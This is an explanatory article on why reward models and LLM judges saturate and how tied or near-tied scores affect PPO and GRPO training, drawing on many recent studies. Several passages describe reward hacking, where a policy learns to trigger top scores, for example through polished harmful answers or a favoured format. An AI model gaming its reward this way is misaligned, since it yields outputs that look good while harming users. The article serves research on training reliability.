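# Reward and value models that score everything highly

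## What does it mean for a reward or value model to saturate?

A reward model is a learned model that scores how good a finished response or other outcome is. AI developers use these scores to compare finished systems and to train language models on tasks where no simple test determines what is right, such as summarising a report or giving medical advice. A value model predicts the reward or success still to come from an unfinished response. Either kind of model saturates when it scores most outcomes at or near the top of its scale. These high scores can be correct if most of the outcomes are good, but a saturated model may also score mediocre or harmful outcomes as highly as good ones. Much of the difficulty in studying saturation is telling these cases apart.

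### The loop of sampling, scoring and updating

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a training loop in which the policy samples a response, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters. Responses that scored better than expected become more likely, and those that scored worse become less likely. The advantage, which is the score minus the expected score, sets the direction and size of the adjustment. The loop repeats, often over thousands of batches. To keep the policy near its starting point, training penalises KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved.

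The scorer comes in several forms. Engineers build the standard one by replacing the next-word prediction layer of a pretrained language model with a layer that outputs a single number (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026). A judge model is a language model prompted or trained to grade responses, often using a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example rubric for finding the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. Its criteria include setting up the two equations, explaining why the best shape is a square, and stating the answer of 144 square units. In mathematics and programming, a checking program can replace the learned scorer and return 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

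A value model instead estimates the expected future reward from the current state, which in a language model is the prompt plus whatever the policy has written so far. In an illustration by Lambert, the prediction rises from 0.45 at the first word to 0.73 at the last, and the response earns a reward of 0.73. A saturated value model would predict, say, 0.97 at every word, for good and bad responses alike. A saturated reward model can also cause the value model to saturate, because the value model is trained by regression on the rewards that responses went on to earn. If the reward model gives nearly everything 0.97, the value model will learn to predict 0.97.

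Two algorithms for the updating step recur throughout this literature. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a value model alongside the policy and computes the advantage of each token (a word or piece of a word) by subtracting the value model's prediction from the reward that followed. It then adjusts the probabilities of the sampled tokens according to their advantages, and clips the update so that no single batch moves the policy far. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, drops the value model, which is typically as large as the policy according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Instead, it samples a group of responses to one prompt and compares each response's score with the group's average, scaled by the group's spread.

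*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes GRPO as a move from absolute reward signals to relative ones. GRPO uses only the differences between rewards within a group. If a scorer adds 10 points to every response, the group average also rises by 10 and the advantages don't change. Under PPO, the extra 10 points cancel out only once the value model has learned to predict them.

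### Why a high score is no fault in itself

Most reward models learn from comparisons. A person, or another model, looks at two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, turns scores into predictions about such choices:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 2 points gives about 0.88, and a gap of 5 gives about 0.99. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

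Adding a constant c to every score leaves the gap between any two scores unchanged, because (r(y) + c) − (r(y′) + c) = r(y) − r(y′). The predicted probabilities and the training loss also stay the same, so the comparison data provide no basis for choosing the original scores over the shifted ones. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states formally that if a Bradley-Terry score that fits the preferences exists, it is unique only up to an additive constant.

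The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt without affecting the loss, because each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt. A score of 12 on one prompt and 3 on another is therefore weak evidence that the first response was better. Multiplying the scores does change the predictions, because they depend on the size of the gap between scores. Doubling all the scores turns a gap of 2 into a gap of 4, which moves the predicted preference from 0.88 to 0.98.

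Scores from published reward models show how arbitrary the level is. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used two well-known reward models to score several names given in response to the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Novak Djokovic, a correct answer, got −1.3 from Skywork V1 and 0.084 from ArmoRM. Martina Hingis, a wrong answer, got −21.9 and 0.031. Because the two models use different scales, Djokovic's negative score from Skywork V1 does not mean a poor rating, and ArmoRM's small scores do not mean that it hardly distinguishes the two players.

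A Bradley-Terry reward model has no maximum score, so "near the top" only makes sense relative to a reference range, such as the scores the same model gives to responses of known quality. Rubric scores, marks out of ten, pass/fail checks and predicted probabilities of success do have a maximum, and for these the level matters. *Focal Reward* (2026) distinguishes the level of rubric scores from the differences between them, since adding a constant to every score on one criterion changes the measured saturation but leaves every pairwise difference the same. Saturation therefore can't be detected from differences alone, and the level alone doesn't show that a model is faulty, because it can change without affecting how the model compares responses.

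### Five answers and four scorers

In an invented example, someone asks how to treat a burn from a hot pan, and the policy produces five answers with true quality 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.0. The last answer would make the injury worse. Four scorers grade all five answers.

| | True quality | Tracks quality | Adds 10 | Squeezes | Top mark for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10.9 | 0.990 | 1 |
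| Answer B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 10.8 | 0.988 | 1 |
| Answer C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 0.981 | 1 |
| Answer D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10.2 | 0.974 | 1 |
| Answer E (harmful) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.970 | 1 |
| Order | | kept | kept | kept | lost |
| Gap between A and E | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Absolute level | | kept | lost | lost | lost |
| Bradley-Terry chance that A beats E | | 71% | 71% | 50.5% | 50% |

The scorer that adds 10 gives the highest scores in the table but is harmless for training on comparisons. It would only cause trouble for someone using a fixed cut-off, such as "publish anything above 0.7", who could fix this by raising the cut-off to 10.7.

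The squeezing scorer has perfect accuracy, which is the usual test of a reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as their true quality, and the squeezing scorer ranks all ten pairs correctly. But accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues measure that with reward variance, the spread of scores over the responses that the policy is likely to give to one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn at random. If the five answers are equally likely, the variance is about 0.12 for the scorer that tracks quality and about 0.00006 for the squeezing one.

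Whether squeezing the scores loses information depends on how finely and reliably the scorer measures. Multiplying the exact scores by 45 would restore the original gaps, and Razin and colleagues point out that practitioners commonly normalise rewards for this reason. If the squeezed scores are rounded to two decimals, however, A ties with B at 0.99, and the harmful answer E ties with D at 0.97. Noise of a few hundredths would also scramble the order, and multiplying by 45 would enlarge the noise along with the gaps.

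Viswanathan and colleagues account for this worry in their measure of discrimination, which counts a pair as correctly separated only if the better answer scores higher by more than a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, the first scorer separates all ten pairs and the squeezing scorer separates none. Rescaling can't help the scorer that gives everything the top mark, because its scores are all the same.

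Published definitions of saturation differ on which of these scorers qualify. *GRRM* (2026), a work on machine translation, measures the saturation rate as the fraction of candidates that receive the maximum allowed score. That rate is 100% for the last scorer and zero for the squeezing one, which never awards exactly 1. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, use an equally strict definition, in which a group of responses is saturated when all of them get the maximum reward. Chen and colleagues count a group as saturated when its average is high and its standard deviation is below a threshold, which they start at 0.06. Both scorers would meet this definition.

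*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, takes the opposite approach. It calls a run "saturated" only when scores within groups still vary but their average is close to a ceiling, and it classifies groups whose scores are all the same as collapse. The broad definition, in which most outcomes score at or near the top, covers the strict ones and leaves open whether the scores still separate outcomes usefully.

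### Four situations that look alike

Reward models often give every response in a group the same high score. Chen and colleagues examined 32,653 groups of eight responses from one training run and found that all eight scores were identical in 24.5% of them. In 95.5% of those tied groups, every response scored at least 0.8, while in only 2.2% did every response score 0.2 or less. They conclude that the policy had learned to satisfy every criterion in the rubrics. That may be true, but the scores alone don't establish whether the responses deserved them. The judge was a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and the policy it graded had about 8 billion.

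A model may score everything highly because the answers really are all good. Yang and colleagues deliberately selected such cases from a standard set of mathematics problems, keeping about 4,300 on which all eight sampled solutions reached the correct final answer. A scorer that gives all eight solutions top marks is right about their final answers, and the problems have become too easy for the policy. *What Broke & Why* treats a plateau near a sensible accuracy as a sign that a run has succeeded, and warns against changing settings to try to improve it further.

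A scorer can also miss real differences between responses. In the burn example, this would be a judge that rewards a calm tone and clear steps but can't check whether the steps are medically sound. Vague rubric criteria have the same effect. For the rectangle question, Chen and colleagues compare their rubric with one from an earlier method that lists general stages, such as identifying a maximisation method. Their more specific rubric lets the judge tell a correct number from a complete derivation. They label a group "rubric-failed" when its responses vary in wording or meaning but the scores barely differ. That label is a bit too strong, because different answers can deserve the same score. Djokovic and Simona Halep, who won the women's singles, are both correct answers to the Wimbledon question, so a scorer should give them equal marks.

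Sometimes a scorer saturates because its scale has too few values. A pass/fail check on the final answer gives a 1 to both an elegant proof and a lucky guess, and, as Yang and colleagues note, it cannot distinguish among responses once all of them pass. A scorer that could detect finer differences would do no better if it were limited to the same two values. But a coarse scale does harm only when responses with the same score differ in a way that matters. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that many reward models give different scores to equally good responses, so the policy learns from meaningless differences. They therefore group the scores into a few discrete levels, which in their training experiments was never significantly worse than using the raw scores and often much better.

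The last possibility is that the policy has learned to trigger top scores. Reward models learn biases from the choices they are trained on. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* shows that Bradley-Terry scores can consistently represent a systematic preference for familiar formats or concise answers, and that this preference reverses the ranking of two responses whenever their difference in format outweighs the difference in quality that the person comparing them noticed. At first this may do little harm, because the policy's ordinary responses vary far more in quality than in format. But training makes high-scoring responses more likely whatever the reason for the score.

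After enough updates, the policy might answer the burn question with five polished versions of answer E, all in the favoured format and all with top marks. This can happen even if the scorer is the same one that ranked the original five correctly, because the responses have moved to the region where its errors are largest. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is one route to overoptimisation, in which the proxy reward (the score that training pushes up) keeps rising while the gold reward (the quality it should track) falls.

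## Why do learned scorers give nearly everything a high mark?

A scorer can give nearly everything a high mark before any policy has learned to exploit it. The causes include how developers trained the scorer and how they use it, for instance whether they show it one answer at a time or ask for a mark out of ten. These causes often occur together, and few experiments change one while holding the rest fixed.

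### Scoring answers one at a time

Most judge models and reward models grade each answer on its own. *GRRM*, a machine translation paper, compared this practice with scoring several answers together. It used two large language models, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1, to judge seven sets of translations between English and Chinese, German or Russian. In one condition, the judge received a source sentence and a single translation. In the other, it received the sentence with two to four translations, and compared them in writing before ranking and scoring them.

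| Judge | Translations shown | Share given the maximum score, by test set | Ranking accuracy, challenge set | Ranking accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | one at a time | 28–64% | 51% | 56% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | together | 22–40% | 89% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | one at a time | 19–47% | 47% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | together | 3–13% | 82% | 68% |

In one example, a Chinese restaurant notice literally offers a "seven-five discount", meaning customers pay 75% of the price. DeepSeek-R1 gave 10 out of 10 to the correct translation, "25% off", and also to "75% off", which is wrong but fluent. When it received both together, it gave the wrong one a 1.

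The challenge set consists of idioms, slang and specialised terms. Each item pairs an expert's translation with the best of four attempts by a weaker model, and the judge should rank the expert's first. The accuracy measure counts a tie as an error whenever one translation is better, so a judge that gives both a 10 fails the item even though it didn't prefer the worse translation. This is how DeepSeek-R1 could get only 47% on a two-way choice, where random scores would get 45%. So part of the jump to 82% comes from breaking ties rather than correcting wrong preferences.

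Some of the top marks were deserved. The researchers noticed that human ratings of randomly picked translations also cluster near the top of the scale, so they included the best-rated and worst-rated candidates in each group from the human-rated test sets.

A similar effect appears outside translation. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had OpenAI's GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers, first with separate marks from 0 to 100 and then by direct comparison. The share of ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. In 3,662 of the pairs that tied on separate marks, the reference labels favoured one answer. Direct comparison picked a winner in 97.9% of these and was right 78.5% of the time. Many of the ties therefore hid differences that the same model could detect.

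Weaker judges gain less from comparing. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters which of two passages better answered a search query, and presented each pair in both orders. The verdict changed with the order in 24% to 45% of pairs. It changed in nearly a third of pairs even when human assessors had given one passage the top grade and called the other irrelevant. When the verdict held in both orders, it was right 85% to 93% of the time.

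### Training a model to score in groups

Large judges are too slow and expensive to score every answer in a training run, so the translation researchers built a smaller scorer, the Group Relative Reward Model. They started with Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model with about 7 billion parameters, and about 18,800 Chinese-English examples, each with two to four translations that Gemini had scored as a group. They first trained the model to imitate the annotated comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for the share of pairs it ordered correctly. The model received a further reward when the gaps between its scores matched the gaps between Gemini's. An output received no reward at all if its scores contradicted its written ranking.

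The finished model ranked 74% of the challenge items correctly, against 38% for a model of the same size trained to score translations one at a time. This comparison probably overstates how much grouping helps, because the second model learned from marks that Gemini had given one translation at a time, and many of those marks were already inflated.

A third model, a Bradley-Terry reward model, helps show how much the training data matter. It also scores translations singly, but it learns from comparisons. It averaged 62% across the external test sets, only 2 points behind the group scorer, but scored just 59% on the challenge set. Scoring one answer at a time seems to do less harm to a model trained on comparisons than to one trained to assign marks.

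The researchers then trained a translation policy against each scorer. Rewards from the single-answer scorer that gives marks rose quickly and levelled off near the maximum early in training. Rewards from the group scorer rose more slowly, stayed below the maximum and did not level off. The lack of a plateau is only weak evidence that the policy kept improving, because a group scorer spreads its marks even when the policy has stopped improving. Ratings from a different judge model are more convincing. For translations from English into seven other European languages, they rose from 66 out of 100 before training to 84 after training with the group scorer.

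Group scoring also has limits. The model was trained on groups of at most four translations, and the researchers warn that its rankings may get worse in much larger groups. Its scores are only relative, so if every translation in a group is poor, the least bad one still gets a high score, and the policy learns to produce more like it. The scorer is also slower than a reward model that outputs a number directly, because it has to write out its comparison word by word.

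### What the training loss leaves undecided

The standard loss for reward models offers another explanation, though for only part of the problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives it from the Bradley-Terry model. For one pair, let m be the margin, meaning the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one. The loss is

L(m) = −log σ(m)

The derivative of σ(m) is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), so the chain rule gives

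dL/dm = −(1 / σ(m)) × σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) = −(1 − σ(m)) = −σ(−m)

Training moves against this gradient, raising the preferred answer's score and lowering the rejected answer's score. The strength of this push is σ(−m), where m is the margin between the two scores, and it equals the probability the model gives to the wrong choice. The strength is 0.88 at a margin of −2, where the model has the pair in the wrong order. It falls to 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.0025 at a margin of 6, about 109 times weaker than at 1. This is sensible if the aim is to predict choices, because training concentrates on the pairs the model gets wrong.

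A comparison has almost no further effect on training once the model scores its two answers far apart, whether or not the model has learned anything about other answers of similar quality. In the burn example, suppose the data contain only two comparisons, in which people preferred A to the harmful answer E and B to E. Scores of 6 for A, 6 for B and 0 for E give a total loss of about 0.005. Raising A to 7 lowers the loss to 0.0034, but so does raising B to 7 instead, so the loss is the same whether the model puts A and B in the right order or the wrong one. The model may still get the order right if it learned what separates A from B on other prompts, but these two comparisons don't train it to.

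Adding direct comparisons of A and B would settle their order but might leave the gap small. If 55 of 100 people prefer A, training stops changing the margin m on average when σ(m) = 0.55, or m ≈ 0.2. The margin reflects how often people agree on the better answer, not how much better it is. If A contains a very important medical detail that few people notice, the fitted gap will still be small. *ResponseRank* (2025) tries to fix this by adding information about preference strength. It ranks comparisons by strength within small groups, so that stronger preferences lead to larger score gaps. When a group contains only one comparison, there is nothing to rank, and the method reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

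None of this pushes scores towards a ceiling, because Bradley-Terry scores have no upper limit. The loss can explain why good answers score closer to each other than to bad ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that the Bradley-Terry model can't represent ties, which may also contribute to the needless score differences that Viswanathan and colleagues criticise. The best reward models agree with 94% of the annotated preferences in RewardBench, a standard test, and with 84% in its harder successor. Those figures show that the models separate good answers from bad ones, but they are little evidence of whether the score differences among good answers are meaningful.

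### Answers missing from the training data

A scorer can only learn distinctions that its data contain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, points out that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, a scorer may learn to prefer certain formats or refusals but not learn to recognize subtle truthfulness. If all the rejected answers to the burn question were rude or garbled, a scorer could predict every choice from tone and layout alone. It would learn more from pairs of similar quality, but people label those less consistently and the labels cost more.

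Excellent answers may also be scarce in the training data. Developers often draw preference data from existing models, which rarely write answers much better than their usual ones. To address this, the translation researchers added a human reference translation to their training groups about half the time.

Mistakes in ranking the best answers can seriously harm training. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared artificial scorers that reverse the order of only the best few percent of answers, or only the worst few percent. When the best answers are misranked, results can look acceptable while the policy stays near its starting point, then collapse as it moves away. The paper concludes that ranking the best answers correctly is enough to guide training, but this is hard to do if the scorer has seen few of them.

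The gap in the data also grows as training moves the policy towards unfamiliar answers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the score as true quality plus a spurious part, which may be correlated in the preference data but not in the policy's new answers. In a case from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

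*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a long, multi-step answer to a mathematics problem. The answer reached the wrong result and ignored the required format, but the reward model scored it higher than 99.8% of all the responses. A separate measure of how much an answer resembles the training data flagged it as unusual, probably because of the format. The researchers chose this single case to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

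The single-answer scorer from the translation study failed on a much larger scale. The policy trained with it began to answer in English when asked to translate into other languages, and the separate judge's rating for the seven European languages fell from 66 to 8 out of 100. The scorer's training examples came from a translation model and probably included few answers in the wrong language, so it had little chance to learn that this was a serious error. But missing examples can't be the whole explanation, because the group scorer learned from the same translations and its policy didn't collapse.

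### Lenient judge models

Judge models often give higher marks than people do. Yu and colleagues had four models grade passages from two standard collections on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant), then compared the grades with those of human assessors. The models graded 45% to 67% of passages too high and only 5% to 12% too low. On average, their grades were 0.5 to 0.9 points above the human ones. Random error could explain some of this imbalance, because a passage with a human grade of 0 can only be graded too high, but the imbalance is large. The models were also about as confident when they wrongly called a passage relevant as when they were right.

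The inflation depended on the passage's quality. In this study, irrelevant passages often got a 1 or a 2 but rarely the top grade, so leniency raised the lowest grades towards the middle of the scale. Lengthening a low-graded passage without changing its meaning also tended to raise its grade, while summarising passages lowered their grades.

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, found more crowding at the top of the scale. They collected preferred and rejected answers to 5,000 prompts and had 12 judge models rate every answer ten times on a scale of 1 to 10. Preferred answers often averaged above 8, and two of the stronger judges gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. The researchers suggest that most answers look good in isolation, which fits the translation results, but they did not test this by showing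 the same judges several answers at once.

Larger and newer models are not reliably stricter. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compared five recent models with human experts on a rubric made up mostly of possible errors. Four of the five were too lenient, which on such a rubric means they overlooked mistakes. A judge with a small average bias can still be unreliable. Grok 4.3 scored only 2 points too high on average, but its individual scores were typically 13 points away from the experts', the worst of the five. GPT-5.4, the most accurate, was slightly too strict on average and typically 10 points off.

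Different judges can give very different marks to the same answers. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several models graded the same solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models from OpenAI used much of the scale, while the marks from two Qwen models clustered near 10. The larger Qwen model, which has 235 billion parameters, clustered its marks more tightly. Isolation alone can't explain this difference, since it affected all the judges alike.

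Some judges avoid both ends of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), a study of clinical scoring, cites earlier findings that language models compress their marks towards the centre. Such a judge wouldn't count as saturated, but it would still give similar marks to good and excellent answers.

*A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) shows mathematically that when a judge's rounded marks fall in a narrower range, two texts must differ more in true quality to receive different marks. For example, if a judge maps true quality from 1 to 10 evenly onto whole marks from 8 to 10, each one-mark step covers 4.5 points of quality.

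### Coarse scales

A scale with few levels produces ties even if the judge isn't lenient. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judge models score 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts, using several scoring formats. They calculated each format's effective number of levels as 1 divided by the chance that two random answers get the same mark.

| Format | Levels offered | Levels it was worth | Prompts with a tie for the top mark |
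|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 2 | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% |
| 1 to 5 | 5 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% |
| 0 to 100 | 101 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% |

The tie rates imply that two of the three judges accepted close to half of the answers, so a general tendency to say yes does not explain the ties in the first row. The scale from 0 to 100 helped less than its length suggests, because the judges used only 33 to 37 of its 101 values, and between 75% and nearly 100% of their marks were multiples of five. Landesberg found similar clustering in GPT-5, which used about 20 values. When it scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, 67% of the pairs tied, compared with 16% in the reference labels.

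Gondara and colleagues also used one judge's scores to select training data, then trained 66 small models. They detected no consistent difference between the formats, but their experiment would probably have missed differences in win rate of less than 3 to 5 percentage points. They suggest that many different selections from this pool of answers were good enough.

Finer scales can also replace ties with random orderings. Figures from Girrbach and colleagues allow a comparison between a scale of 1 to 5 and a scale of 1 to 10, with GPT-4's preferences as the standard. For a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, the longer scale cut ties from 43% of pairs to 27%, while correct orderings rose by 11 percentage points and wrong ones by 4. For InternLM2.5, a smaller model, ties fell from 69% to 34%, but correct orderings rose by about 17 points and wrong ones by about 18, roughly what breaking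 the ties at random would have produced.

Even the end points of the scale affect how high the marks are. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on 13 scales and converted all the marks to a range of 0 to 100. On a set of difficult chatbot prompts, the average was 97.4 with a scale of 0 to 5, 93.3 with 0 to 100, and 88.3 with 0.3 to 0.7. Across all the tests, 14.2% of marks differed by more than 10 points from the same answer's mark on the 0 to 5 scale.

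An unusual maximum had a much larger effect. With a scale of 6.2 to 7.2, 81.5% of marks differed by more than 10 points, probably because the judge gave a round 7, which converts to 80. An average near the top of the scale may therefore partly reflect which numbers a language model tends to write.

Some of the lost detail remains in the judge's probabilities. Before it writes a mark, a language model assigns a probability to each possible mark, and a standard procedure keeps only the most probable one. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that this can give two answers the same mark even when their probabilities differ. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 9 and a 40% chance of a 10, and another a 60% chance of a 9 and a 40% chance of a 5. Both get a 9, but their probability-weighted average marks are 9.4 and 7.4. Girrbach and colleagues found that scores based on such probabilities put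 pairs in the right order up to 5 percentage points more often than ordinary marks out of ten with ties broken at random.

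## What happens to training when the scores stop differing?

GRPO learns only from the differences between scores in a group, and its formula for the advantage shows what happens when those differences shrink or disappear. For a response with score r,

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

| Scores in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight answers, all 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 for all |
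| Seven answers with 1, one with 0 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 for each 1, −2.65 for the 0 |
| 0.97, 0.98, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.007 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.212 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |

When all eight answers score 1, the formula divides zero by zero. Implementations avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator, so every advantage comes out as 0. The rewards then contribute nothing to the policy update, whether the eight answers are all excellent or all harmful. If just one answer fails, the advantages are no longer zero, and training pushes strongly away from the failed answer and weakly towards each of the other seven.

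The last two rows have the same advantages, although the score gaps are 30 times larger in one than in the other. A group with nearly tied scores therefore influences training as much as one with widely spread scores, while a group with exactly tied scores has no influence.

### When near-ties amplify noise

Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's scores can make a small lead count as much as a large one, whatever the group's size. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a work on recommender systems, shows that the squared advantages add up to the same total in every group of a given size that isn't exactly tied. If seven answers score 0.98 and one scores 0.99, the best one gets the same advantage as a single correct answer among seven wrong ones. The small constant in the denominator softens this only when the spread of scores is about as small as the constant. *When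 Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers per group, the division keeps only the sign of the difference, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 1.

Whether this is harmful depends on what the small gaps reflect. If they reflect real differences in quality, the division helps. In the burn example, it would restore the signal from the squeezing scorer, which had the right order but tiny gaps.

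*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes the harmful case by writing each score as true quality plus random noise. If four answers are equally good and the noise is about 0.01, their scores might be 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99. GRPO would then make the 0.99 answer more likely and the 0.97 answer less likely because of noise alone, and scoring the same answers again could reverse the two.

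Random errors should largely cancel over many batches, though they still make updates wasteful and erratic. Systematic errors don't cancel. If a scorer gives good answers nearly equal marks but adds 0.01 for a favoured format, the format determines the sign of the advantage every time. *GRRM* warns that any wrongly ordered pair within a group pushes the policy in the wrong direction, and because of the division, a tiny error can push as hard as a large one.

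### How silent are saturated groups in practice?

Yang and colleagues trained two language models with ordinary GRPO on the mathematics problems for which all eight sampled solutions had been correct. Across eight benchmarks, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score rose only from 28.2 to 28.9, while the 4-billion-parameter model's rose from 35.8 to 38.7.

The larger model's scores on individual tests changed more than its average did. Its score on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 13.1% to 27.4%, while its score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 38.9% to 31.3%. It could not have improved that much at mathematics if none of the groups had provided a training signal.

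A likely explanation is that many of the problems were not fully saturated. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time has a 66% chance of solving it eight times in a row, which would pass the researchers' filter. If the model then attempts the problem eight more times in training, there is a 34% chance that at least one solution fails, and that failure gets a large negative advantage. Eight correct solutions are therefore weak evidence that the model can learn nothing more from a problem.

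### What changes without the division

A variant called Dr. GRPO computes the advantage by subtracting the group mean from each score, without dividing by the standard deviation. It also drops a term that adjusts for response length. Scores of 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99 then give advantages of −0.01, 0, 0 and +0.01, while 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 give −0.3, 0, 0 and +0.3. Near-ties no longer have outsized influence, but a group with identical scores still gives no signal.

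*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* tested removing the division with a Bradley-Terry style reward. The policy trained without it won more comparisons on two chatbot benchmarks and gave more varied answers. The division made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise, as with a reliable pass/fail check.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* gives a standard deviation between 0.354 and 0.535 for a group of eight pass/fail scores with at least one pass and one fail (its formula differs slightly from the one used in the table above). Dividing by the standard deviation can therefore change the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of at most about 1.5. With scores on a fine scale, the standard deviation can be arbitrarily small, so there is no such limit.

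In very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation also changes which pass/fail prompts matter most. If the policy succeeds on a prompt with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) cites earlier work showing that GRPO then effectively maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of p. The slope of that function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when p is 0.5 and about 10 when p is 0.99, so an almost solved prompt gets five times the weight of one that the policy solves half the time. In groups of eight, the almost solved prompt would give all passes 92% of the time, and those groups would provide no training signal. The remaining groups would produce a strong push away from a failure.

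There is also an argument for keeping the division. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) notes that it evens out the size of advantages across prompts, which makes the gradient less variable and training more stable. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models trained to act over several steps, compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, on four tasks. Their best success rates were within a percentage point of each other on three tasks. On the fourth, crossing a slippery grid, GRPO reached 70.9% and Dr. GRPO only 23.2%. Dr. GRPO also makes a second change, so the result doesn't show that removing the division caused the gap.

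One compromise is to subtract each group's own mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. A near-tied group then has little influence if other groups in the batch have widely spread scores. But if nearly every group is close to a tie, this divisor is small too, and dividing by it amplifies the noise again.

### What still moves the policy when advantages are zero

The training objective usually contains more than the rewards. In the version of GRPO that Yang and colleagues use, it has the form

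(advantage-weighted change in the policy) − β × (KL divergence from the reference policy)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If every advantage in a batch is zero, the first part contributes nothing, but the penalty still pulls the policy towards the reference policy, which is usually its starting point. A long run of tied groups could therefore slowly undo earlier learning. Some developers also add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choice of words varied. It too continues to act when all the scores are the same.

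Wang and colleagues measured this imbalance by sorting prompts into six equal groups by how much the rewards varied between attempts at the same prompt. The gradient from the rewards grew steadily from the lowest-variance group to the highest, while the gradient from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus stayed about the same, so these two terms had more influence relative to the rewards when variance was low. The researchers argue that this leads to "template collapse", in which the model's reasoning looks varied but hardly depends on the problem.

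One experiment tested whether reward variance matters for learning by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Each of four training runs used only one quarter of the prompts at each step, chosen by reward variance. Success rates were 21.1% for the quarter with the highest variance, then 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0% for the quarters with progressively lower variance. A measure of how strongly the reasoning depended on the puzzle fell from 0.95 to 0.73.

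The experiment shows that the model learned less from low-variance prompts, but not that high scores were the reason. The model solved so few puzzles that many of the low-variance groups probably consisted of failures. The prompts may also have differed in difficulty, which could affect learning regardless of variance.

### Reward variance and the speed of training

Razin and colleagues provide the main theory of how small score differences slow training. They study standard training on expected reward, which doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so small gaps in score give small updates. Their central quantity is reward variance, written Var(r) below, which depends on the policy's likely responses. A scorer can therefore have a variance close to zero even if it makes fine distinctions between answers that the policy almost never gives.

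Reward variance limits the gradient, which is the average of each response's advantage times the direction that makes the response more likely. If the advantages are small, so is the average. Wang and colleagues write this limit as

size of the reward gradient ≤ C × √Var(r)

where C depends on how strongly the policy's parameters affect its probabilities.

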